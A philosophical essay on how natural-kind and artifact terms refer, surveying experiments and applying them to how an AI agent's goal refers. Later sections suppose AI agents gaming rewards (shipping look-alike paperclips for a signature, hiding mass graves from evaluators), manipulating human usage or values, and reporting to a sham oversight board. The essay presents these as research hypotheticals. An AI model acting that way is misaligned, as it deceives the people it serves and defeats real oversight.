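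Bianchi is right that people can name a kind that has no hidden nature. His account also makes sense of the armchairs, because English and French speakers may have named two different groupings. But something has to determine which grouping a word names, and he acknowledges that this, the qua problem, may be the hardest one he leaves unsolved. The chemistry that samples of water share largely determines which grouping "water" names. For "pencil", it is hard to see what could determine this except people's ideas about what pencils look like and what they are for. Schwartz's description would then still help determine what the word names when someone introduced it, even if later speakers did not need to know the description.

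Bianchi's principle would not make every goal equally stable. If "pencil" and "jade" both name groupings, the agent with the pencils still has a more stable goal than the agent hoarding jade, because chemists can divide jade into different kinds but can't do this with pencils. On his account, how a discovery can affect a goal depends on the kind that the word names.

### When the rules run out

Olivero and Carrara (2021) survey the debate in *On the semantics of artifactual kind terms* and find problems with every account so far. In her doctoral thesis, *On the Semantics of Artifactual and Social Kind Terms*, Olivero defends a hybrid account that combines elements of descriptivism and externalism. Michael Devitt, Kim Sterelny and Thomasson had already developed hybrid accounts.

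On the hybrid account, people who introduce a word avoid the qua problem by having in mind a description of at least the category of thing they are naming. Facts about the thing can then settle the details. Olivero treats the resulting rules as conditional. If the samples of water are a chemical compound, then "water" applies to whatever has the same composition, and chemists can find out what that is. If the samples turn out not to be a compound, the rule does not cover the case, and people have to decide what to do with the word based on their interests.

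The rule for "pencil" would direct people to the features that matter for an artifact, such as its function. If pencils turned out to be organisms, people would have to decide whether to keep using the word for them. Olivero considers disputes about such cases to be negotiations over how people should use a word, so she does not expect research to settle them.

Her main evidence is that people seem to have conflicting intuitions about similar cases. Many may agree with Putnam that robot cats would still be cats. But Thomasson imagines ornithologists who name a new bird, the Key sparrow, and later learn that every one they saw was a mechanical toy planted by a birdwatcher. We would probably then say that there are no Key sparrows. Olivero also mentions the okapi. Zoologists first called it *Equus johnstoni*, as if it were a kind of horse, and renamed it *Okapia johnstoni* when they found that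 it was related to giraffes. This example is weaker because zoologists kept the second half of the name and were talking about the same animals throughout.

A critic could complain that the hybrid account fits whatever people do. On this account, people decide whether to keep or drop a word after a surprising discovery, and the account does not predict which they will choose. This is a fair criticism of it as a theory of language, but the past use of "pencil" may not settle what to say about pencils that breed.

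If so, discovering that pencils are organisms would leave unsettled what the agent's goal requires. The agent would have to ask the school, or work out what the school wants pencils for. Designers could tell it in advance to accept anything the children can write with. As with gold and platinum, an agent that helped decide what counts as a pencil would have a reason to favour whatever was cheapest to supply.

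## What have experiments found about how people apply the two sorts of term?

Putnam, Schwartz and Marconi relied mostly on their own sense of what people would say if pencils or chairs turned out to be something strange. Since the 1980s, psychologists have presented similar stories to children and adults. The best-known early experiments seemed to show a sharp difference between natural kinds and artifacts, but later ones suggest the difference is smaller.

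### Raccoons and coffeepots

The psychologist Frank Keil described his experiments in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). He told children about doctors who took a raccoon, dyed its fur black with a white stripe, and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it. He then showed them a picture of an animal that looked just like a skunk and asked what it was. Most five-year-olds said it was a skunk, but most nine-year-olds said it was still a raccoon. In a matching story, someone sawed the handle and spout off a coffeepot, cut an opening in it and filled it with birdseed. Children of all ages said it was now a bird feeder.

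*Under Pressure from the Empirical Data* (Miller 2007) describes similar experiments in which a dog comes to look like a sheep. When the dog was only wearing a costume, almost all children aged four or over said it was a dog. When an injection had given it curly fur and made it bleat, more than 75 per cent of those aged seven or over still said it was a dog.

Psychologists usually explain such answers with psychological essentialism, the view that people believe each natural kind has a hidden nature that makes its members what they are. People can believe this without knowing what the nature is, as speakers in 1750 may have believed it of water. The coffeepot seems to have no such nature, so it can become something else.

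But the two stories differ in more than whether the thing changed is an animal or an artifact. The raccoon kept its parents and nearly all of its insides, while the coffeepot lost its shape and its use and also gained a second maker, who wanted a bird feeder. Any of these changes could explain why the children gave the coffeepot a new name.

In 2002, Charles Kalish asked adults more directly about the boundaries of kinds. In one experiment, which Miller reports, 19 people read about disputes, such as two biologists disagreeing over whether an animal is a horse. They then rated, on a 20-point scale, whether something could be partly a horse and whether experts discover the boundary or decide it. High scores meant that membership is all-or-nothing and that experts discover the boundary. For all-or-nothing membership, exactly defined categories such as prime numbers averaged 18, vague ones such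 as friendship averaged 4, and the 40 natural kinds averaged 12. Participants consistently gave water high scores and fish low ones, although both are standard examples of natural kinds.

In another of Kalish's experiments, people considered cases such as one in which expert biologists had to classify a plant that seemed halfway between a marigold and a dandelion. They were more likely to recommend further research for natural kinds than for artifacts, which fits Schwartz's remark that nobody researches what a sloop is. But when people were asked whether one of two disagreeing groups of experts must be wrong, the average answer was near the middle of the scale for both natural kinds and artifacts. These answers fit LaPorte's view of vague words better than Kripke's account.

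### Tea and salt water

Whether people call a liquid water seems to depend on more than how much H2O they think it contains. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested this in four experiments with 159 undergraduates. When students estimated the H2O content of various liquids, they put tea at 91 per cent and salt water at 83 per cent on average, although people call salt water a kind of water and don't call tea one. They were right about the order, because brewed tea contains proportionally more H2O than seawater does. Malt's other tests suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people consider it water.

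The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea is water with something in it, and that people say "tea" because the more specific name is more useful. This is a good reply, since someone who denies that a cup of tea is "water" may only mean that it would be misleading to call it that. But even if she is right, an agent that counted every liquid with more H2O than seawater as water would pour tea into the town's reservoir.

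Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's experiments in Italy with chemists as well as laypeople. Laypeople estimated that liquids with "water" in their ordinary description were 69 per cent H2O on average, and that other liquids, such as tea and juice, were 51 per cent. The chemists' estimates were 96 and 68 per cent. (The true average for the second group was about 76 per cent.)

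Other participants rated how typical each liquid was as an example of water. For both laypeople and chemists, the best predictor of these ratings was how central the liquid was to human life. Estimates of H2O content did not help to predict the laypeople's ratings and helped only slightly with the chemists'.

The chemists did differ from laypeople when the question was about composition. They were more likely to accept that things everyone calls water, such as river water, are "only partly water", but just as willing to call them types of water. Chemists who say both things seem to have a strict use of the word as well as the everyday one.

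Nationality and education matter too. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study by Edouard Machery and others in ten countries, which included a story about a newly discovered liquid much like XYZ. Indonesian and Indian participants were less likely than Americans to judge by hidden structure in that story, but more likely to do so when the story concerned lemons that an explosion had turned into something like oranges. People with more education judged by hidden structure more often, especially for water. People who share Putnam's verdict on XYZ may therefore do so partly because of their schooling.

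### One sense or two?

Malt's results suggested that "water" has a strict sense, which covers only H2O, and a looser one in common use. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, propose that natural-kind terms in general are similarly ambiguous, referring sometimes as the causal-historical theory holds and sometimes as descriptivism holds, depending on the conversation. One example is the catoblepas, a beast that medieval writers described as having scales and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal exists, but the reports came from encounters with wildebeest. People were more willing to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest than that catoblepas exist. An agent with the goal of protecting catoblepas would protect wildebeest on the causal-historical reading and have nothing to protect on the descriptivist one.

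In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) looked for the two senses in people's answers to Twin Earth stories. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about a substance or animal with all the familiar features of water, gold or tigers but a different inner nature, then chose one of three statements: that it was (for example) water, that it was not, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, "not truly water at all".

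| Kind in the story | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of the people who read about water gave Putnam's answer. When the story described a liquid that neither looked like water nor had its composition, 81 per cent said that it simply wasn't water. So people did not choose the mixed answer for every strange liquid.

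The third option may have attracted people who were just unsure, so Tobia and colleagues asked another 182 people to rate its two halves separately on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.73 for the statement that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind and 4.39 for the statement that there is a sense in which it does not, both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

They also tested whether the situation affects people's answers. They told 456 people either that a university had to provide the substance or animal for a science test, or that a town restricted its use, for example by requiring approval for home pools of water. People were more likely to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule than in the science test. In a more realistic case, the fish looked and tasted like salmon but had been genetically modified to grow all year round. People were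 more willing to call them salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, most from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, showed this pattern, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it.

These results fit the two-senses hypothesis but don't establish it. People may instead weigh appearance and inner nature together in a single judgement. Tobia and colleagues compare this to the word "healthy". Whether someone calls orange juice healthy may depend on whether its vitamins or its high sugar content matters more at the time, but that doesn't require "healthy" to have two meanings.

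*Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019) presents evidence from three experiments that people consider both appearance and underlying nature when they apply natural-kind terms. People's judgements about whether a term applied came in degrees, and were stronger the more closely a new sample resembled the standard ones. These results fit poorly with Putnam's same-liquid condition, which a sample either meets or fails, and with theories that rely on appearance alone.

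A larger study counts more directly against the view that natural-kind terms have two senses. In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?*, Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues (2023) gave 600 people stories about new samples that looked like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and asked three sets of questions about them. The answers did not match the two-senses view's predictions, but were consistent with the view that deep structure alone determines membership in the kind.

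Tobia and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on words like "artist". People say that someone who paints only for money is an artist in one sense but not truly an artist. Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual character concepts*, report three studies suggesting that general features of language use explain such answers better than a special type of concept with two sets of criteria does. If people readily agree that "there's a sense in which" something is so, their agreement is weak evidence that a word has two senses.

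The effect of context seems the most secure of these findings because it doesn't depend on that phrase. People in those experiments only rated plain statements, such as that the fish from the laboratory are salmon. It is still unclear whether context selects one of two meanings or changes the weights within one meaning.

### Boats, teapots and bottles

If people think of artifacts as having anything like an essence, the obvious candidates are function and the maker's intention. Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson tested function in *Do Artifact Concepts Have Cores?* (1992). They described objects that did the normal job of a familiar artifact but had very odd physical features, such as a rubber sphere, pulled by dolphins, that carried people over water as a boat does. Participants often refused to call such objects by the familiar name. They also often used the name for objects that had the usual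 physical features but a different function. So the normal function was neither necessary nor sufficient for the name.

Bloom's theory about makers' intentions could explain the first result, since a rubber sphere hardly looks like an attempt to make a boat. In 2000, Susan Gelman and Bloom showed three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults simple objects, such as a newspaper in the shape of a hat, and said either that someone had made the object on purpose or that it had come about by accident. All three groups were more likely to use the name of an artifact, such as "hat", when they heard that the shape was deliberate, and more likely to name the material when they heard that it was accidental. This shows that intention affects the name when the shape stays the same, but not that intention would be enough without the shape.

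In a 2001 study, Adet Matan and Susan Carey tested whether people classify an artifact by its maker's purpose or its user's. In one story, somebody made an object for making tea and somebody else used it to water flowers. Adults and six-year-olds mostly went by the original purpose and called it a teapot, but four-year-olds did not do so reliably. Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, argue that adults treat the function a designer intended as something like an artifact's essence. This view can be reconciled with Keil's coffeepot, because the person who sawed off its spout redesigned it, whereas the person who watered flowers only used the teapot.

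Steven Sloman and Malt disagree. In *Artifacts Are Not Ascribed Essences, Nor Are They Treated as Belonging to Kinds* (2003), they argue that no single factor, including function or intention, explains how people name artifacts. Some of their evidence comes from a study of 60 ordinary containers that they published with several colleagues in 1999. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese largely agreed about which containers were similar, but their languages grouped the containers under names differently. For example, the containers Americans called "bottles" did not all share one name in Spanish. The boundaries of a word like "bottle" must therefore depend partly on the history of the language, as Marconi's armchair suggests.

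The situation also affects how people apply artifact terms. Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues found that drawing attention to an object's function can change which objects people apply an artifact noun to. They explain this with a model in which such nouns have several dimensions, and context helps to determine how those dimensions combine. The finding resembles Tobia and colleagues' result with salmon, and the model resembles the "healthy" explanation of that result.

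People in the experiments still apply the two sorts of term differently. With water or salmon, they consider, among other things, a hidden nature that chemists or biologists investigate. With boats and teapots, they consider shape, use and the maker's purpose, which nobody needs a laboratory to find out. This supports Schwartz's view of what people look for, but not the simpler idea that each artifact word is defined by its function.

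### Do the answers show what words refer to?

A defender of Kripke and Putnam can object that these surveys measure how people apply words, not what the words refer to, and the two differ when a prospector mistakes pyrites for gold. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, point out that it is far from clear what sort of variation in people's use would count against externalism. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, objects that answers to such stories record only people's initial responses. Someone who says the Twin Earth liquid is water might change her mind after talking to a chemist, and on an externalist view her willingness to accept correction may matter more than her first answer.

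Surveys can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Psychologists and philosophers have often tested the reference of proper names with stories modelled on Kripke's, but experiments in Toorman and Haukioja's *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* suggest that people's answers to those stories never tracked reference. The sound of a word can affect the results too. When Mazzuca and colleagues asked 17 Italians to list types of water, four wrote white spirit, a paint thinner, probably because its Italian name, *acquaragia*, contains *acqua*, the word for water.

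The reply is that the prospector doesn't know what pyrites is made of, whereas participants who read the Twin Earth stories know that the liquid isn't H2O, and many still say that in some sense it is water. Miller adds that Kripke and Putnam themselves appealed to what ordinary people would say, for instance about reptiles that look like tigers. If most people don't say what the two expected, the theory loses some of its evidence, though it could still be true. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the original argument was weaker than it looked.

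Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, accept part of the objection and change the method. They prompt participants to use a kind term and see what the participants apply it to, instead of asking for opinions about reference. This is closer to how linguists study ordinary speech. The results were still mixed, and participants contradicted themselves, so asking for opinions is probably not the only cause of the mixed results.

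People may also react differently when a discovery concerns a whole kind. Keil's raccoon was a single animal, but in Putnam's example all cats turn out to have been robots. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) consider discoveries about whole kinds the critical test of essentialism. In *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, they found that people did not use words as essentialism predicts in these cases either. They interpret the results as support for a broadly Fregean view, on which a concept can change when people learn something new. If that is right, a goal about cats might come to cover different things after such a discovery, even if everyone kept using the word "cat".

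### Writing a goal in ordinary words

Suppose a town tells an agent to keep it supplied with salmon, and the agent finds the laboratory's fast-growing fish. Whether people count these as salmon depends on the situation they have in mind. If the town wants dinner, the fish will probably do. If it wants to preserve the salmon in its river, they probably won't. Both answers fit ordinary usage, so the designers have to tell the agent what the salmon are for, even though "salmon" is a natural-kind term and seemed to need no such explanation.

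A goal about boats needs a different addition. An agent that counts anything able to carry people across water as a boat might produce rubber spheres, which most people wouldn't call boats. One that went by shape alone might produce hulls that can't carry anyone. The designers could ask for objects that both look like ordinary boats and work as boats. That would be safer than using either test alone, but it would rule out some new designs that people might later call boats.

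The agent could instead ask people whether an unusual case counts. This would help, but people's answers change with the question. An agent that wanted the modified fish to count could improve its chances, without lying, by asking about a market stall rather than a laboratory. The designers, or someone with no interest in the result, would therefore have to choose the questions. The designers would also have to decide what the agent should do when people disagree, since "water in one sense but not in another" doesn't settle whether to fill the tank.

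## Does an AI's goal refer to what the human word refers to?

When a town tells an AI agent to keep it supplied with salmon, what the town has asked for depends partly on what people mean by "salmon". But the agent's goal is whatever inside it steers its choices, and that may not be anything like a word. Theories of reference describe speakers who learn words from one another, so they apply to the agent's goal only if something connects the goal to those speakers. Whether such a connection exists depends largely on how the agent came to have the goal.

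### Formulas, instructions and training

Designers can write a goal by hand, as a function that gives a number to each state of the agent's model. The diamond maximizer's goal is one example. Programmers may name one of the variables "paperclip" for their own convenience, but the program would run exactly the same if they named it "x7".

Sometimes a program's code shows what the program is about. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a short program that prints "5009 is a prime number" after finding that no whole number from 2 to 5008 divides 5009 evenly. Being prime means having no such divisor, so anyone who reads the code can see why the output is about primes. By contrast, the code of a program that counts paperclips would show which tokens it counts, but not that the tokens stand for physical paperclips. That connection has to come from the designers or from the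 program's cameras and other sensors.

Designers can also state a goal in ordinary language. Many AI agents now run on a language model, a system trained on a very large collection of texts to predict the next word. Someone types "keep the office supplied with paperclips", and the agent acts on the instruction.

An AI can also acquire a goal in training that nobody stated. Developers reward some behaviour, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until that behaviour becomes common. The network may then contain an internal representation of paperclips, a pattern of activity that usually arises when paperclips are present, and the system may act to bring about whatever triggers that pattern. This can also happen in an agent that takes instructions in words, so what its words refer to could differ from what its actions aim at.

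### Reference from training texts

Some researchers doubt that a language model's words refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It learns to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word to coconuts. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

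Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that people wrote the texts a model learns from, so the words in them are more than strings of symbols and have histories that lead back to things in the world. In their example, Luke reads a one-sentence article that falsely says Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel proved. Luke can now talk about Peano, although his only belief about him is wrong. If Luke can refer to Peano this easily, perhaps a model can too.

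In Kripke's version of the causal-historical theory, someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. A language model may have no intentions at all, and if so, its words can't inherit their reference in this way.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states and tries to show that their words refer anyway. People mostly use names automatically, without thinking about matching earlier speakers, so he holds that in later use it is enough not to intend a departure. Only when a speaker first picks up a name does something have to keep her use in line with earlier use. In people this is an intention to use the name as earlier speakers do. Koch argues that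 training plays this role in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as the texts use them, and the model can't decide to use a name differently, for example by calling an aardvark Napoleon.

Koch's argument is fairly persuasive for a model that has only learned to predict text. But developers then train models to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly, which could unintentionally change how a model uses a word. Koch relies on the prediction stage to keep a model's usage consistent with human usage. He accepts that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, but he thinks they have not done so.

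Koch extends his conclusion from names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms. A paradigm term applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to certain samples in the actual world. For example, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. Koch's examples include "gold", "jade", "tiger" and "electron", and social terms such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball), but no everyday tools.

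If Putnam was right about pencils, a model can inherit the word "paperclip" as it inherits "gold". If Schwartz was right, and people apply such words by a description, inheritance is harder to explain. Koch points out that if Barack Obama's name had a descriptive meaning, a model trained only on text would have trouble telling which of the many things people write about him belonged to that meaning. The same would be true of "paperclip". A model could perhaps still refer to paperclips by relying on their makers' idea of what they are, as Thomasson's outsiders do with toasters. On this argument, an instruction about gold is more securely connected to gold than an instruction about paperclips is to paperclips.

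### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025) replies to Mandelkern and Linzen in *Language Models and Externalism*, published in *Computational Linguistics*. He argues against what he calls naive externalism, the idea that a word's history is enough to determine what it refers to, and he sees this idea in their argument.

He holds that an explanation has to say why one thing is the case rather than another. The history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because people used the word in the presence of H2O, not XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so the history of the word leads back to oxygen too.

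A naive externalist might answer that speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure samples of H2O and never for pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists' use varies with what they are doing. A chemist who asks for more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but in an experiment sensitive to isotopes her request would mean something else. To defer to the right uses, a speaker needs some grasp of which ones matter, and naive externalists wanted to avoid requiring such knowledge.

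This is the qua problem again, and it is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference. It is weaker against Koch's account, on which people have already used their intentions and background knowledge to settle that "water" names the liquid, and the model only has to inherit that reference. Ostertag's other objection does apply to Koch, since Ostertag thinks the intention Kripke describes, to keep the same reference, is an essential part of the chain. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require speakers to defer to others, but he doubts both.

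### Wheeler on designers' intentions

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks Koch reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In his view, a model never joins a chain of speakers, because training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which. If someone counted how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, what Kant meant by his sentences would not affect the count.

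Wheeler holds that a model's outputs can still be true or false, because its designers built it to produce true answers. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it works as its designers intended. He also describes emails that his bank addresses to "Samuel", the first name of both Wheeler and his son, who share an email account. Nobody at the bank is thinking of either of them when a message goes out, but each message is about one of them in particular because of the general purposes of the people who set up the system.

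Part of his evidence about how models work is weak because it comes from ChatGPT's answers to his questions about itself, and he acknowledges that the system can't observe its own workings. The answers also conflict. He cites some of them against Koch, but in another ChatGPT describes its words as inheriting their reference from human sources, which is close to Koch's view.

The two accounts can imply different referents for the same goal. Wheeler suggests that a model treats names more or less as descriptions. If so, an agent asked to protect the catoblepas has nothing to protect, because no animal fits the description. On Koch's account, the goal may still refer to the wildebeest behind the legend. If Wheeler is right, a model's words would lack some of the protection against error that samples give to human words.

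Both accounts concern the words a model produces. Koch says he is asking what the words refer to, not what the model refers to in using them. If an agent wrote "I have ordered more paperclips", the sentence could be about paperclips even if the agent's choices depended on a representation that responded equally to paperclips and hairpins.

### What training fixes

Cappelen and Dever's account covers such representations as well as words. They argue that what an AI system represents depends on its history and surroundings, so they think researchers who look inside a network to find out what it represents are looking in the wrong place. Similarly, nobody could learn why a banknote is valuable by examining its fibres, because its value depends on what people do with it.

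Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that rates loan applicants. Its developers trained it on thousands of old cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted it whenever its ratings differed from the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training takes the place of Kripke's naming ceremony, so that the system's output means "high risk" even though the system has no intention to use words as others do.

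People can disagree about what a system trained on labelled examples represents. Suppose a programmer called Pat mislabels three people as high risk. The system might represent what all the cases with that label have in common, which is being either high risk or one of those three people. Or it might represent what Pat intended the label to indicate. Now suppose developers train an office robot on photographs labelled "paperclip", and every clip in the photographs is steel. The robot's goal may cover only steel clips if it represents what the photographed clips have in common, but it includes plastic ones if it represents what the labeller intended.

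Systems trained on the same labels can also sort cases differently because developers score their errors differently. If a system gives a true case a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the penalty hardly changes under the Brier score, a common method, but rises by half under log loss. Cappelen and Dever suggest favouring the interpretation that gives people the most knowledge when they rely on the system's outputs. This is reasonable for a credit rating, but less so for a goal. Designers of the office robot need to know what it will pursue, even if another interpretation would be more useful to them.

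Cappelen and Dever's example of a cancer detector bears directly on scientific change. Developers train the detector on labelled cases, then let it adjust its own categories as it sees new ones, and after some years its classifications differ from the original labels. It might have become better than doctors at detecting cancer. It might have begun to track just one of several medically distinct conditions that "cancer" lumps together. Or it might have begun to track some meaningless feature of blood chemistry. Cappelen and Dever ask whether its outputs are still about cancer in each case, and they think it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people decide how to interpret these systems. LaPorte says something similar about jade, but the detector may have been using the new category for years before anybody noticed that there was something to decide.

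### The pointers problem

AI safety researchers have encountered a similar problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, a LessWrong post, John Wentworth (2020) points out that people care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees and other people's happiness. In a model of the world, these are latent variables, which the model includes to explain observations. Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to such a variable, and what it means for them to correspond.

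Some variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, though there are probably no ghosts. But "tree" seems to refer to something, because trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and an observer can learn something about the next tree by examining one. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this. Paperclips probably pass the same test, since anyone who has examined a few can predict a good deal about the rest. But the test doesn't show where the pattern ends, so the alien could notice paperclips and still have no view on whether a clip 20 nanometres long is one.

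If an AI tries to help people using their model of the world, it inherits their mistakes, but its own model may not contain the things they care about. It also can't just aim to make people think that things are going well. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world lower when they see mass graves in its news reports, but the AI may learn only that they prefer mass killings to stay out of the news.

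A capable AI would presumably have a good understanding of what people mean by their words. This removes only part of the difficulty, though some think it removes most of it. An ordering agent whose training rewards it whenever the office manager signs for a delivery may understand perfectly what a paperclip is, but it will still have reason to send a box of anything that looks like paperclips at a glance. Designers need some way to make the agent's goal depend on what it knows about paperclips rather than on the signature.

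### Optimised to track

Teleosemantics is one proposal that could help determine what a representation inside such an agent is about. It holds that a representation refers to what some process has optimised it to track accurately. For example, a street map and a city carry information about each other, but only the map is about its counterpart, because somebody adjusted the map to fit the city and not the other way round. The process need not involve a mind, since natural selection can do the optimising. The idea is close to Millikan's proper functions.

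The proposal explains mistakes well. If training shaped a pattern of activity to track paperclips, the pattern misfires when a hairpin sets it off, just as a brittle clip fails to do what it was made to do. But it is often unclear what training optimised the pattern to track. The robot's training rewarded matches with the labels, so it might have optimised the pattern to track paperclips, things that look like paperclips in photographs, or whatever the labeller would call a paperclip.

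Cappelen and Dever describe a bank with the same problem. Its programmers first train a system to spot loans that people will not repay. Later they train it simply on the overall health of the bank's finances, and profits rise. "Loans that will improve the bank's finances" seems an incomplete description of what the system now looks for. If a human adviser said that was what he looked for in an application, the bank would feel he was holding something back. He must be looking for some other feature because it improves the bank's finances. In the same way, the purpose of the training may explain why a system tracks a feature without identifying the feature.

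A system that keeps learning while it pursues its goal faces a further risk. If its reward rises with the number of paperclips it counts, further training may lead it to count other things as paperclips instead of making its representation more accurate. On the optimisation view, the representation would then no longer refer to paperclips, and the agent would have no reason to correct it.

### Whatever people call paperclips

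Designers might avoid some of this by telling the agent to go by human usage. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, calls the general idea a compressed pointer. An agent can aim to cooperate with "human goals" before it knows much about them, and then find out what they are. Similarly, an agent could aim to supply whatever people call "paperclips". Nobody would have to answer Petersen's questions in advance, because the agent could ask.

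Wanting whatever people call paperclips differs from wanting the things that are in fact paperclips. Philosophers call the first a de dicto reading and the second a de re reading. If people began to call staples "paperclips", an agent with the de dicto goal should start supplying staples, while an agent with the de re goal should carry on as before, since renaming staples doesn't turn them into paperclips.

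The de dicto goal also gives the agent a reason to change what people say. It might be easier to persuade an office to call bent wire offcuts "paperclips" than to make good clips. Demski describes the general danger that an AI with the goal of satisfying human values might manipulate people until their values are easy to satisfy. Designers could remove this motive by limiting the goal to whatever people called paperclips in 2026, but the agent would then have no guidance on products that nobody had thought of by then.

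Human speakers defer to experts without having this problem. Putnam relies on experts to tell elms from beeches, but if he wants an elm for his garden, he wants a tree of that kind, whatever it is called. If botanists swapped the two words, he would ask for a "beech". He uses their practice to settle which kind he is talking about, much as people use a sensation to pick out heat. A designer could try to copy this arrangement by letting human usage determine which things the agent's goal covers, without giving the agent the goal of matching that usage. This works best where there is a kind for experts to identify. With paperclips, usage may be most of what determines what counts as one.

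Demski suggests something similar for cases where an AI understands a subject better than the people it serves. In his example, people want to eliminate depression, which they think of as a single condition, while the AI represents it as several problems that reinforce one another and has no variable for depression. People can still come to believe that the AI's estimates track the truth about depression better than their own, as they might trust a brilliant psychiatrist. The AI's goal would then be to do well according to the model that people consider the best guide to what they care about. The AI has to aim for agreement with the truth as people understand it, because if it aimed for agreement with people's own estimates, it could succeed by fooling them.

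Words such as "I" and "my" raise a separate difficulty that "paperclip" does not. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* discusses what happens when designers copy human values into an AI and those values refer to the person who has them. A father's wish that his own children do well might become, in the AI, a wish about the father's children or about whatever the AI counts as its own.

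### Aims in prose

AI developers already write some of their aims in ordinary language and use them in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains how Claude should behave and why. It generally gives priority to safety, meaning that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Such a document states a goal in words, but whatever training produces then guides the model.

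Good behaviour after such training would not show what the model's representation of "oversight" covers. A model could behave well in every test by tracking what people call oversight, if the tests only included situations where that is also real oversight. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where they differ, such as a committee that everyone calls an oversight board but whose members sign every report without reading it. A model that tracks the label would report to this committee, while one that tracks real oversight would look for someone who reads the reports.

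## Are artifact goals more fragile than natural-kind goals?

Neither artifact goals nor natural-kind goals are more fragile in every respect. Even if an agent's goal covers exactly what its designers meant, the agent will keep learning and people will keep changing how they live. Natural-kind goals are more vulnerable to discoveries about what things consist of, and artifact goals to changes in what people do.

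Consider three agents. One collects whatever is the same liquid as its samples of river water, one hoards jade, and one makes paperclips. Five kinds of change would affect them as follows:

| What changes | Water | Jade | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deeper theory redescribes the kind | Survives if the agent can find its samples in the new model | Survives on the same condition | Survives if the new model still has a place for clips, and for paper and people if the goal depends on them |
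| The kind turns out to be several kinds | Small ambiguities, as with heavy water | Ambiguous | Hardly affected, since clips already vary in material |
| The kind turns out not to exist | Almost impossible, because the samples exist | Possible if the goal assumes that jade is one mineral | Almost impossible, and the agent could make the missing thing |
| Social practice changes | Unaffected | The boundary can move if the agent follows what traders call jade | The boundary can move |
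| Makers and users disappear | Unaffected | Nobody remains to settle the ambiguity | Anything from no effect to no paperclips, depending on what makes something a paperclip |

### New theories

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that redescription is several problems, some much harder than others. In the easiest case, the two models are connected by a bridge law, a statement that links a term of the old theory to a term of the new one. An example is "something is water if and only if it consists mostly of H2O". The agent can then replace "water" with "H2O" throughout the goal.

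Other categories have no such law because they are multiply realizable, meaning many different arrangements of matter can fall under them. Pain is the standard example, since humans and chimpanzees can both feel it although their brains differ. Paperclips seem to be another. No list of the arrangements that count as paperclips would ever be complete, because somebody can always design a new clip. Pärnpuu adds that an agent may not notice its list is incomplete. An agent that knew only one genetic route to blue eyes, for example, would not realise it had overlooked the others.

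By this measure the paperclip goal is harder to translate than the water goal. But the agent needs a translation only if it gives up its old categories. According to *ontology identification*, a realistic agent would have a map of the world with several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Such an agent could learn particle physics and still count paperclips. According to the same entry, nobody has yet proposed a way to do probability theory with maps of this kind, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

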